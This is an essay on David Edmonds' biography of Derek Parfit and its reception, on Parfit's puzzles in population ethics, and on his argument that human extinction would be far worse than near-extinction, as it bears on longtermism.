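# David Edmonds' biography of Derek Parfit and Parfit's legacy for longtermism

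## The biography, its author and its subject

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was an English moral philosopher who spent nearly all his working life at All Souls College, Oxford. In April 2023 Princeton University Press published *Parfit: A Philosopher and His Mission to Save Morality*, by the philosopher and journalist David Edmonds. It is the first biography of him, according to *Parfit*, a notice on the University of Oxford's practical ethics site. Parfit gave no media interviews and was little known outside universities, but The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, describes longtermism, altruism and existential risk as "essentially Parfitian" concerns.

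Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acts on them. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Much longtermist work aims to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Parfit contributed a body of argument about people who do not exist yet, though he did not found the movement. He turned population ethics, the study of how to judge acts that change who will exist or how many people will, into a field. According to Edmonds (2023) in the *New Statesman* article *Derek Parfit*, philosophers before Parfit had written little on the subject, and least of all about what anyone owes to merely possible people.

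### Two books and a deadline

Parfit took his degree in history, changed to philosophy during a two-year fellowship in the United States, and in 1967 won a Prize Fellowship at All Souls, a research college with no undergraduates. Dancy (2020) notes in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, that Parfit never completed a philosophy degree. He made his name in 1971 with an article on personal identity. When he applied to stay on in 1973, he promised the college three books, none of which appeared. By 1975 he was stuck and thinking of writing a book called "Future Generations" instead. In 1980 he applied for a Senior Research Fellowship, in effect a job for life. The college extended his existing post to 1984 and warned him that he would have to leave if he had not produced a substantial book by then.

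*Reasons and Persons* came out in 1984, and All Souls gave Parfit the fellowship. The book deals with rationality, with what makes someone the same person over time, and with what present people owe to future ones. Dancy notes that consequentialism, which judges acts by how good their outcomes are, is the only ethical theory that plays a significant part in it.

The second book, *On What Matters*, runs to about 1,900 pages. Two volumes appeared in 2011 and a third in 2017, after Parfit's death. Parfit wanted to reconcile three traditions that most philosophers regard as rivals. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes the resulting "Triple Theory", on which the best forms of Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism converge. Rule consequentialism is the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Parfit also wanted to show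 that morality is objective, so that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or feels.

Dancy reports that in 1996 Parfit offered Oxford University Press a book called *On What Matters*, about the goodness of outcomes, distributive justice and future generations. The work he eventually published under that title was largely about the theory of reasons and about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Most of what longtermists took from Parfit was therefore in print by 1984, before the decades of work that occupy much of the biography.

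### A pupil as biographer

Edmonds read *Reasons and Persons* as a young graduate in the 1980s and adored it. Parfit then supervised his dissertation on future people for the BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy. (The American magazine Commonweal describes Parfit as a co-adviser.) Edmonds later wrote a PhD under the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards, who became Parfit's wife. He told the podcaster Ben Yeoh that he was the only student both Parfit and Radcliffe Richards had taught (Yeoh 2023, *David Edmonds*).

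Edmonds already knew many of the people in the story, could get information from them easily and had his own sense of their characters. He also had diaries that Parfit kept at the ages of ten and eleven. The first half of the book, about the sociable and widely curious young Parfit, was not what Edmonds had expected to write. As a student, he had also worked on the problems that effective altruists read Parfit for.

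The same ties are a reason for caution. Johnny Lyons, in the Dublin Review of Books' *Up Mount Improbable* (2023), argues that Edmonds keeps too little critical distance from Parfit, and blames shared habits of thought as much as personal loyalty. Parfit loved cases like the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, and Edmonds had already written a book about it. Edmonds also shares some of Parfit's conclusions. He told Yeoh that a life in the future is as valuable as a life today, and that only uncertainty justifies counting it for less. He refused a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, because he agrees with Parfit about how great a catastrophe extinction would be.

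Edmonds is still willing to criticise Parfit. In the same interview he volunteers that some philosophers dislike the way Parfit does moral philosophy, that both books are longer than they should have been, and that the main project of *On What Matters* has not convinced many people. Any partiality shows in what he leaves unexamined. Stephen Mulhall, reviewing the biography in the London Review of Books in June 2023, complains that Edmonds adopts Parfit's trust in far-fetched thought experiments without asking whether such cases favour theories about outcomes from the start. In the trolley case, the reader has to rank one death against five and cannot ask who let people near an unguarded railway. The complaint matters for Parfit's arguments about future people because he builds those from imagined cases too.

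### Parfit's gamble

The biography has 23 chapters. The first half follows Parfit's life in order, and the second half is organised by theme, because there were fewer and fewer events to narrate after he settled at All Souls. By Mulhall's count, perhaps six chapters are devoted wholly or partly to Parfit's ideas.

In the last chapter, "Parfit's Gamble", Edmonds tries to explain why the outgoing schoolboy became a near-recluse. Phillips (2024) traces the three explanations he considered in *Parfit*, a review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Edmonds first assumed that Parfit was autistic, but nobody from Parfit's early life brought up autism unprompted, and many were scornful of the idea. He then considered the pills and alcohol that Parfit took to get to sleep. He eventually concluded that Parfit had autistic tendencies all his life and mostly masked them when young, but that he also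 partly chose his narrower later life. Parfit gave up much of what other people live for, on the chance that his philosophy would be good enough to make up for it.

Edmonds writes that Parfit's life can reasonably count as worthwhile if his work is of seminal value, and will look wasted if it is not. He leaves readers to judge the work, though he himself thinks Parfit's "gamble paid off". Edmonds speaks here of self-sacrifice, but Parfit's devotion to his work also affected other people. When the philosopher Susan Hurley, his former partner, was dying of cancer, she invited him to dinner. She had helped him finish *Reasons and Persons* when he was too exhausted to go on. He declined because he was busy with his book, and Lyons finds little excuse for this.

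Phillips asks what Parfit got in return for his sacrifice. Nearly everyone would agree that if any work of philosophy could justify it, *Reasons and Persons* could, but *On What Matters* had a much cooler reception. The gamble looks like a good one if Parfit made it in the feverish years before the 1984 deadline, because it produced the first book, but less so if he made it afterwards, for the second.

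The later date fits Edmonds' own evidence better. He told Yeoh that *Reasons and Persons* might never have appeared without the college's ultimatum, so the book owed at least as much to a threat as to a way of life Parfit chose. He also said that Parfit pursued architectural photography as a second passion until about 2000, and after that had only philosophy. If the gamble strictly means giving up everything else, it covers the writing of *On What Matters*. By then the arguments about future people had been in print for about fifteen years. Someone who admires Parfit for those arguments has little reason to think they required the last and narrowest part of his life.

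Reviewers who doubt the verdict take the later date for granted. Mulhall holds that the gamble failed by Parfit's own criteria, since he did not persuade the colleagues he respected, and that Edmonds never argues that Parfit was right and they were wrong. Lyons calls the verdict "premature and unstable". There is a case for Edmonds' verdict, though. Parfit set himself a harsh standard. According to Prospect's *Mr Morality* (2023), he often said that his life had been wasted if his arguments did not succeed. Edmonds asks only for seminal value, which a book can have without winning agreement, as most important philosophy does. Phillips credits Parfit, together with Thomas Nagel, T. M. Scanlon and others, with reviving the reputation of non-naturalism, the view that there are moral truths that do not reduce to the facts that science studies. But he also sees a difficulty in the subtitle's "mission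 to save morality". If non-naturalism is true, it was just as true in the decades when philosophers ridiculed it, so morality did not need Parfit to save it.

### Character and argument

Mulhall's deeper objection is to the choice of genre. The Stoics and Epicureans practised philosophy as a way of living, so a critic of their thought had to look at their lives. Parfit did not see philosophy this way. Mulhall thinks readers need to see how Parfit sorted good arguments from bad, which six chapters cannot show. He finds only two places where Edmonds strikingly links an idea to the man. Parfit's theory of persons gives the body a small role, and he paid little attention to his own body; he also rejected retributive punishment and seems never to have felt resentment. Mulhall adds that Edmonds offers no such link for the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can be wrong if the people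 it seems to harm would not otherwise have existed. If temperament has no bearing on whether an idea is true, discussing Parfit's life alongside his ideas mostly invites readers to dismiss the ideas as one peculiar man's projections.

Other reviewers agree with Mulhall that the book is short on argument. Lyons thinks Dancy's twenty-page memoir explains Parfit's thought better than the whole biography does. An admiring reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum also wanted more of Parfit's arguments and the objections to them. Phillips, however, thinks the book introduces newcomers to Parfit's puzzles well. These judgements are compatible, because the book works as an introduction but doesn't give readers enough to decide whether the arguments about future people are sound.

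Simon Blackburn liked Edmonds' biography but disputed Parfit's philosophy. The bookseller Akademibokhandeln quotes him calling the book "an exemplary biography". In the notes to *David Edmonds, Parfit* (Blackburn 2023), his review for the journal *Society*, he cites Aristotle for the idea that understanding moves nobody to act without desire. He allows that people can improve or master their passions, but "not from a position outside all of them". Parfit came to believe in reasons that hold whatever anyone desires, so the disagreement concerns the foundations of *On What Matters*. It affects *Reasons and Persons* less, since Dancy finds no metaethics in that book. A reader could agree with Blackburn about the nature of moral judgement and still have to face Parfit's cases about future generations.

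In *Imperfect Parfit* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2024), Daniel Kodsi and John Maier link Parfit's temperament to his doctrines much more forcefully. When a philosopher lives a radically limited life and denies the importance of things that most people find central, they argue, we should assume by default that his narrowness hid those things from him, not that he saw further than everyone else. They trace Parfit's attempt to reconcile the great moral theories to his distress at disagreement. They also point to his phobia of logical symbols, which led him to insist that colleagues explain technical results in population ethics to him in plain English. In their account, All Souls enabled these tendencies when it should have checked them.

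Some of this criticism is fair whatever one thinks of psychological explanation, since a theorist who cannot follow the formal work in his own field is at a disadvantage. But Kodsi and Maier concede that speculation about Parfit's psychology cannot by itself refute his claims about death. When they explain those claims by his character, they first suppose, for the sake of argument, that the claims are mistaken, so his temperament might explain the mistake but cannot show that he made one.

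Edmonds had discussed the issue in the interview with Yeoh, more than a year before their essay appeared. He called Parfit "a natural consequentialist", someone who found it as easy to feel for strangers, the dead and people not yet born as for those closest to him. Edmonds set out two possible responses without choosing between them. The first is that this undermines the philosophy, because a man so unlike everyone else would naturally accept conclusions that repel them. The second is that how Parfit reached his conclusions makes no difference, because if an argument is compelling, so is its conclusion. Yeoh leaned towards the second. Edmonds also complained in the interview that one hostile review, which he did not name, got Parfit's philosophy badly wrong, though he thought Blackburn's criticism fair.

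The second is right about the steps of an argument, which are valid or invalid whoever takes them. It is less secure about Parfit's premises, which are often judgements about imagined cases, because it is reasonable to ask whether an unusual person's reactions to such cases are good evidence. The answer varies with the claim. Parfit may have found it easy to believe that a future life counts for as much as a present one, but Edmonds, who has no reputation for a strange temperament, believes it too. Parfit's temperament is also a poor explanation of his response to the most notorious result in population ethics, the claim that, for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. He named it the repugnant conclusion and spent decades looking for a theory that would avoid it, whereas a natural consequentialist might have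 been expected to accept it calmly.

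## Parfit's puzzles about future people

Parfit was looking for a theory that he called Theory X. It had to solve the non-identity problem and the mere addition paradox, and avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the less famous Absurd Conclusion. The non-identity problem comes first here because it takes away the most natural reason for caring about later generations, which is that careless policies will harm them.

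### Depletion or conservation

Suppose a country can either deplete its natural resources or conserve them. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for the next two centuries. Later generations will live much worse than people would have under conservation, though their lives will still be worth living. Most people think depletion would be wrong, and would explain this by saying that it harms those later generations.

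One of those later people, whom we can call Anna, is born 300 years after the choice. She grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if her parents had conceived two months later, they would have had a different child. A national policy on resources affects which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they have children, and these effects spread down the generations. After three centuries, probably nobody alive under depletion would have existed under conservation. So conservation would not have given Anna a better life, because she would never have lived. The same is true of everyone else alive in her time, and the earlier generations gained from depletion. The policy therefore seems wrong even though it is worse for nobody.

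In *Future generations*, Parfit (1982) used resource depletion to make this point. His last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), makes it with an example about one family. Clare knows that any child she conceives now will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, but if she doesn't, the child she has cannot complain that waiting would have been better for him.

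Edmonds applies the reasoning to the past. The Irish Times quotes him as saying that he, a child of refugees, "certainly owes his existence to Adolf Hitler", and that the same is probably true of most of his readers.

These cases are awkward for person-affecting views, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The appeal of such views is clear from the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. But strong versions imply that neither depletion nor Clare's choice is wrong. Parfit added a more extreme case, in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Human history would end with them, yet the strong view implies that nothing would have gone wrong.

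Some philosophers accept the result. David Boonin agrees that Clare's choice would make things go much worse, but holds that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. His view implies that a risky energy policy that kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later is not wrong either, which he admits is hard to believe. Others take a two-tier view, on which there are reasons to protect people like Anna, but weaker ones than if the policy had made them worse off. Parfit held that whether the policy made them worse off makes no moral difference.

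Others say that such acts wrong the later people in some other way, perhaps by violating their rights. Parfit replied with the case of Sarah, who could only have children who would die at forty. Most people think it would not be wrong for Sarah to have a child. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if only Clare acts wrongly, the reason must be the other child she could have had instead. This argument is convincing about Clare but less so about the energy policy, because killing people plausibly wrongs them even if they owe their existence to the policy that kills them.

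### From the total view to the repugnant conclusion

In 1984 Parfit proposed that, if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life than those who would otherwise have existed. This principle explains why depletion is bad without appealing to harm to anyone, but it doesn't apply when the numbers differ. The simplest theory that covers those cases is the total view, which holds that, other things equal, an outcome is better if it has a greater sum of well-being.

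On a scale where zero marks a life that is no longer worth living, ten billion people at level 100 have a total well-being of 1,000 billion, while two thousand billion people at level 1 have a total of 2,000 billion. On the total view the second world is better, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. However well off the ten billion are, a large enough population at level 1 will have a higher total. Parfit compared such a population to a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk but together hold more than a few full ones.

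The obvious fix is to compare averages, which favours the first world by 100 to 1. But if everyone alive were in torment at minus 100, adding people in torment at minus 90 would count as an improvement because it would raise the average.

Another repair is to count only the well-being above some critical level, say 20. A life at 19 then counts as minus 1, and a life of torment at minus 100 counts as minus 120. Adding a thousand people at level 19 makes the world worse by 1,000, whereas adding five people in torment makes it worse by only 600. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

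A third proposal is that extra good lives add less and less value as their number grows, up to some limit. Parfit replied that extra lives of suffering surely do not matter less and less. But if only the value of good lives is limited, and the limit applies within each period of history, the Absurd Conclusion follows, as Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. It concerns an enormous population in which nearly everyone lives very well but one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. This population would be very bad if it all lived in one century and very good if it were spread over ten billion centuries.

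### Adding people who harm nobody

The mere addition paradox leads to the repugnant conclusion without assuming the total view, so rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid that conclusion.

| Outcome | People and levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 100, 10 at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 at 75 | 1,500 | 75 |

A+ is A with ten extra people, whose lives are well worth living and who take nothing from the first ten. Their existence does not seem to make things worse. B has the same number of people as A+, with higher total and average wellbeing and no inequality. The first ten each have 25 less than in A+ and the other ten each have 35 more, so B seems better than A+. But if A+ is not worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A, provided that any two populations can be ranked as better, worse or equal.

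The same steps then apply to B. If each round doubles the population and cuts the level by a quarter, sixteen rounds lead from ten people at 100 to 655,360 people at about 1, which is a small version of the repugnant conclusion.

Anyone who wants to stop this has to give something up:

- The average view denies that A+ is at least as good as A, since the average falls from 100 to 70. A critical-level view denies it too if the level is above 40.
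- A perfectionist, who gives special weight to the best things in life, can deny that B is better than A+, because the best lives have got worse.
- Larry Temkin, a philosopher close to Parfit, questions whether "better than" always carries over from one comparison to the next.
- Someone who denies that all populations can be ranked can say that B is neither better nor worse than A, and that after enough such steps the result is worse than A.
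- Defenders of the total view keep every premise and accept the conclusion.

### How far Parfit got

Edmonds reports that Parfit was sure Theory X had to exist and was still looking for it after several decades, when he died. His last papers give more detail, and by then he had changed his mind about some important things.

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit combined two claims that seem to conflict. The first is that every life worth living makes the world better, and the value of adding such lives never runs out. The second is that enough excellent lives are better than any number of lives that are much less good. These claims would contradict each other if value were a position on a line, so Parfit denied that value works that way. Being a doctor may be neither better nor worse for you than being a fairly successful writer, and also neither better nor worse than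 being a slightly more successful writer, although the second writing career is clearly better than the first. So even if A is not worse than B, and B is not worse than C, A may still be worse than C. Similarly, each small step down from an excellent world might lead to a world that is not worse than the one before it, even though many such steps lead to a world that is worse than the first.

He tested the idea on a harder version of the paradox. In World A, some number of people live at 100. In the second world, the same number live at 101 and a million times as many live at 95. In the third, everyone lives at 99. Parfit accepted that the second world is better than A. He therefore had to deny that the third is better than the second, even though a million people gain four points for every person who loses two. He admitted that this was not plausible in itself, but found it easier to believe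 than the repugnant conclusion.

One of the arguments Parfit was answering assumes that enough extra people can always make up for a slight loss of quality. John Broome thinks this argument rests on a fallacy and so never needed Parfit's solution. In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo argues that the solution itself has objectionable implications.

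The other change concerned non-identity. At EAGxOxford, an effective altruism conference in 2016, Parfit said he wanted to undo some of the damage he had done when he first wrote about the problem. He had encouraged people to think that only an impersonal principle, such as "more happiness is better", could explain what is wrong with Clare's choice. He now thought the explanation could appeal to what is good for people. On this view, existing can be good for someone even though never existing would not have been worse for them, so an outcome can be *less good for* people without being *worse for* anyone. Clare's choice is less good for people in this sense because her child gets forty years of life, while the child she could have had instead would have got eighty.

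He also argued that the narrower principle is defective in its own right. Consider three outcomes, in each of which one of three people never exists:

- Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80.
- Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60.
- Harry lives to 80 and Dick to 60.

If we judge outcomes only by whether they are worse for someone, the first outcome is worse than the second because of Tom, the second is worse than the third because of Harry, and the third is worse than the first because of Dick. Parfit thought it obvious that all three are equally good.

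The 2017 paper builds on this with a two-part principle. An outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Parfit used it to rank a million people at level 1,000 above a hundred billion at level 1, although the second group has a hundred times the total. He then asked whether some number of people at 100 would be better or worse than twice as many at 75, which is the comparison at the centre of the paradox (outcomes A and B in the table above, if the first group has ten people). More than thirty years after *Reasons and Persons*, he wrote that he could only begin to answer.

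He had also not settled how to argue about it. In the 2017 paper he says that one of his old mistakes was to reject a strong argument merely because its conclusion was implausible. In his 2016 defence he comes close to making the same mistake. He explains how the premise could be false, but in the case of the million people who gain four points, almost the only reason to believe his explanation is the wish to avoid the conclusion.

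Parfit submitted the 2017 paper, marked as unfinished, on 1 January of that year and died early the next morning. He had hoped to say more about what matters in a fourth volume of *On What Matters*, which he described as a rewriting of the part of *Reasons and Persons* on future generations. Beard and Kaczmarek found no version of it among his drafts. They think his published principles together meet all four of his conditions, so his search may have been nearly over. That seems generous, because Parfit wrote that the two-part principle does not by itself show how to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and the view he relied on to avoid it requires the denial he found implausible. Edmonds' description of Parfit as still searching is closer to the texts.

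### Does a theory have to avoid it?

A growing number of philosophers and economists think Parfit should not have required a theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al. 2021), a statement in the journal *Utilitas*, 29 researchers agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They also think the field has paid too much attention to avoiding it. Their reasons differ. Some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure, and others doubt that it makes sense. The group includes Broome and several philosophers prominent in longtermism, such as Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves.

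If they are right, Theory X is easy to find. The total view solves the non-identity problem because its rankings don't depend on which people exist. It avoids the Absurd Conclusion because it counts good and bad lives the same way whenever they occur. The mere addition argument is no longer a paradox once its conclusion is acceptable. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion was the only one of Parfit's four conditions that the total view failed.

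The statement is most effective against people who automatically reject any theory that implies the repugnant conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that no theory can avoid the conclusion without giving up some other principle, so rejecting every theory that implies it means deciding in advance which principle to give up. But the signatories disagree about their reasons, so the statement gives readers little help in deciding whether the conclusion is true.

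Parfit had also answered the common explanation that people resist it because they cannot imagine very large numbers. He replied that people can understand the claim that *no* number of such lives would be enough, even if they cannot picture the numbers. His worry was partly about what would vanish from such a world, including art, science and deep friendship, and adding up well-being more carefully does not address that loss.

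### Who came first

Edmonds told Yeoh that the study of obligations to future people "really didn't exist before Derek". Taken literally, this is wrong. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that the aim should be the greatest total happiness rather than the greatest average, even where extra people would bring the average down. Beard and Kaczmarek find the nearest forerunner of the repugnant conclusion in the work of the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, in 1927. They note that Sidgwick made similar observations but did not find the conclusion implausible. Narveson published his first article on utilitarianism and new generations in 1967, the year Parfit won his fellowship at All Souls.

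Parfit was not the only philosopher to find the non-identity problem. In *Rights, interests, and possible people* (1976), he argued that people whose lives are worth living are not worse off than if they had never existed. Thomas Schwartz used similar reasoning in 1978 to argue that the present generation owes its distant descendants much less than people suppose. In 1979 Robert Adams applied it to the problem of evil, asking whether people can regret past evils without which they would never have been born, much as Edmonds does with Hitler. Gregory Kavka's article on the non-identity problem appeared in 1982, in the same issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* as Parfit's "Future Generations".

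Parfit named these problems, connected them and showed that solutions to one made another worse. Edmonds went on to say that Parfit was the first to come up with "a whole set of puzzles" about future people, and that claim is much easier to defend. In *Derek Parfit as I Knew Him*, McMahan calls him the "progenitor" of population ethics. McMahan was working on his own thesis by 1978, and Parfit later helped to supervise it. He thinks it may have been the first doctorate wholly within the field. McMahan was a close friend of Parfit's, but the dates support his account. Arrhenius (2000) wrote in *Future Generations* that the search for a satisfactory theory had been going on for about thirty years, which puts its start at about the time Parfit began to publish.

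### What longtermism needs

Longtermism needs some answer to the non-identity problem. Almost any policy with effects centuries from now will change who is alive then, so if an act is bad only when it is worse for someone, hardly anything done today could be bad for the distant future. But longtermists need not accept Parfit's answer. On a two-tier view that gave people like Anna half the usual weight, depletion would still be wrong if it lowered the quality of life for enough generations.

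Someone can object to depletion without accepting the total view, or having any opinion about whether a larger population is better, because the objection is that people will live badly when others could have lived well. Even a person-affecting view can give us a reason to prevent terrible futures. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a version on which nobody is required to create happy people but everybody is required not to create miserable ones. The case for making sure that there are future people at all needs a further premise, either that extra good lives make the world better or that something else of great value would be lost with humanity.

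Theory X is also unnecessary, at least for most decisions. Parfit told the Oxford conference that the non-identity problem was only "indirectly relevant" to effective altruism. His late views also give less weight to the number of lives than his reputation suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that those views might not justify giving up some of the best things in life now to prolong a future that held only lives barely worth living.

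Parfit made another concession relevant to longtermists in the 2017 paper. He thought it defensible to hold that we ought to give a smaller benefit to existing people even when a greater benefit to future people would make things go better, just as parents may save their own child before several strangers. An argument about which future is best therefore does not settle what anyone has to do. But he warned that if every generation made the same choice, each would leave the next a little worse off, and together they might "wreck the Earth".

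## Parfit's argument that extinction is far worse than near-extinction

Parfit (1984) ends the main text of *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which difference is greater. He expected most people to say the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

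Parfit thought extinction would be far worse because humanity's future could be so long. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed. A war that killed everyone would prevent the rest of that history, while a war with survivors might only interrupt it.

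Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would regret the loss of future achievements. Parfit thought the most progress might come in non-religious ethics, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Since the second group can accept the argument, it does not depend on the total view. Even someone who thinks that extra happy lives stop adding value beyond some number per century can accept it, because extinction removes all the later centuries.

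Edmonds retells the comparison with a war that kills 7.5 billion people rather than 99% of the population. In a world of 8 billion, that leaves 500 million survivors instead of 80 million, which makes it easier to believe that they would rebuild.

### The numbers, and whether survivors would recover

The near-extinction loss is the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people, and the extinction loss is the further difference between that war and one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people, the near-extinction loss is 7.92 billion deaths and the extinction loss is 80 million more. If we count only deaths, most people are right that the near-extinction loss is greater, since it is 99 times as large.

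But the extinction loss also includes everyone who would have lived later. If the survivors would have recovered, the ranking reverses once there are more than 7.84 billion equally valuable future lives. A world of 8 billion people who live for 80 years has about 10 billion births a century, so one such century would be enough. With 100 billion future lives, the extinction loss is over twelve times the near-extinction loss.

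The assumption about recovery matters a great deal. Let *F* be the number of future lives that peace would bring, and *p* the share of them that would still come about after the 99% war. Then:

- near-extinction loss = 7.92 billion + (1 − *p*)*F*
- extinction loss = 0.08 billion + *pF*

If *p* is a half or less, the extinction loss cannot be the larger one, however long the future is. If *p* is 0.9, it can be at most about nine times larger. Parfit's claim that it is "very much greater" therefore holds only if recovery is close to full.

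Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, doubt that standard economics supports the assumption of full recovery from near-extinction. In one model of fertility, social norms determine how many children people want and have, whatever they earn. The population might grow again after a catastrophe but would never catch up with its earlier path. A war that killed 99% of people would then also eliminate 99% of the future population, and this loss would be 99 times the further loss from killing the remaining 1%. They reach a similar result for any war that destroys capital in the same proportion as people, because wages and wealth per head stay the same and parents have as many children as they otherwise would have. Only the Malthusian model, where scarce natural resources cap the population, clearly predicts that survivors would fill the world again.

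Economists mostly regard the Malthusian model as irrelevant to modern fertility, which is now below replacement in most high- and middle-income countries. Over a billion years, though, it seems more likely than not that land or energy would limit population again, which would then end up the same size whether there had been war or peace. That favours Parfit, but his comparison depends on this guess about the very distant future.

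### Good lives, whenever they come

The argument also requires future lives to be good on balance. According to Edmonds, Parfit did not think it obvious that human life up to now had been a good thing, given how grim much of it was. If later lives were as grim, *F* might be a sum of misery that extinction would prevent. Parfit relied on the hope that lives would become much better if people did not ruin their chances, and that intelligent life might last for billions of years and spread to other galaxies. He said less about why this was likely. In 1984 he wrote of the future of ethics that "it is not irrational to have high hopes", which is a modest claim for so much of the argument to depend on.

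The argument also requires that lives keep their value however far in the future they are. Economists who assess public projects often apply a social discount rate, which reduces the weight of benefits and harms by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5%, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. In *Against the social discount rate*, the economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit (1992) argued that this practice confuses time with things that often go along with it. For example, distant effects are harder to predict, and later people may be richer. These are reasons to give particular effects less weight, but they do not grow by the same percentage every year or apply to every effect.

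Edmonds made the same distinction in his interview with Yeoh, where he accepted discounting only for uncertainty. Suppose a store of nuclear waste has a one in two chance of leaking in 500 years, and a leak would kill a thousand people. Discounting for uncertainty means counting this as 500 deaths. Pure time discounting would reduce that number further just because the victims live so far in the future.

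Even a small pure discount rate would undo Parfit's ranking. At 1% a year, an endless future with 100 million births a year counts for about 10 billion present lives. At 2%, it counts for about 5 billion, below the 7.84 billion threshold even if the survivors recover immediately.

In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen acknowledges that most moral philosophers think the pure rate of time preference should be zero. He defends a positive rate on the ground that each generation may be partial to those nearer to it. Parfit allowed some partiality of this kind in his last paper. Such partiality affects what present people have to do about extinction, but it does not make extinction a less bad outcome.

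### What other people think

Parfit offered no evidence for his guess about most people's views. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested that guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the cause of the catastrophe open, and had it kill 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Usually more than 80% of them put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and these participants then said which of the two differences was greater.

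Schubert and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants and 855 Americans to a plain version of the question or one of four variations. One variation was about zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and the fourth described that future as better than today in every conceivable way. They gave only the plain and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Among participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, the table shows the share who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was the greater one.

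| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit correctly guessed that most people would disagree with him. Fewer than a quarter of the public took his side, even though the wording favoured his view. With 80% dead, the first step causes only four times as many immediate deaths as the second, not 99 times as many. The other versions help to explain the disagreement. People seem to focus on the victims, so more of them notice the end of the species when the victims are zebras or when humans are sterilised and nobody dies, though the sterilisation result fell just short of significance in the American sample. People also tend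 not to think about the long term unless prompted.

The utopian version assumes Parfit's premises about recovery and good lives, and most people then accept his conclusion. This suggests that the public and Parfit differ less in their values than in what they have in mind when they answer. But that doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since between a quarter and a third of the public samples still disagreed with him. The last group agreed with him almost unanimously, but this is weak evidence for anything except that the question measures what it should, because its members came from an effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to existential risk, where they had probably met the argument already.

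Schubert and colleagues replicated the main pattern across their own samples. Later work has mostly asked different questions. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% to 70% of American and Chinese participants thought extinction within about a century would be bad. One of the strongest reasons Americans gave was the loss of all human progress, which sounds like the view of Parfit's second group. But when 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

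The median American in one of these studies put the chance of extinction at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% to deserve top priority. An exercise that lowered the required figure did not change how people ranked extinction against other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome is by its probability, did not change the ranking either. So a person can agree that extinction would be terrible, and even that it is fairly likely, without wanting to put it first.

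### From Parfit to longtermism

Parfit compared outcomes without giving their probabilities. Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the argument to priorities. In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", he considered what utilitarians should do if humanity could settle space. Delaying settlement would lose an enormous number of potential lives, but extinction would lose all of them, so he concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed. In his 2013 article "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom quotes Parfit's three outcomes and widens the concern from extinction to any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

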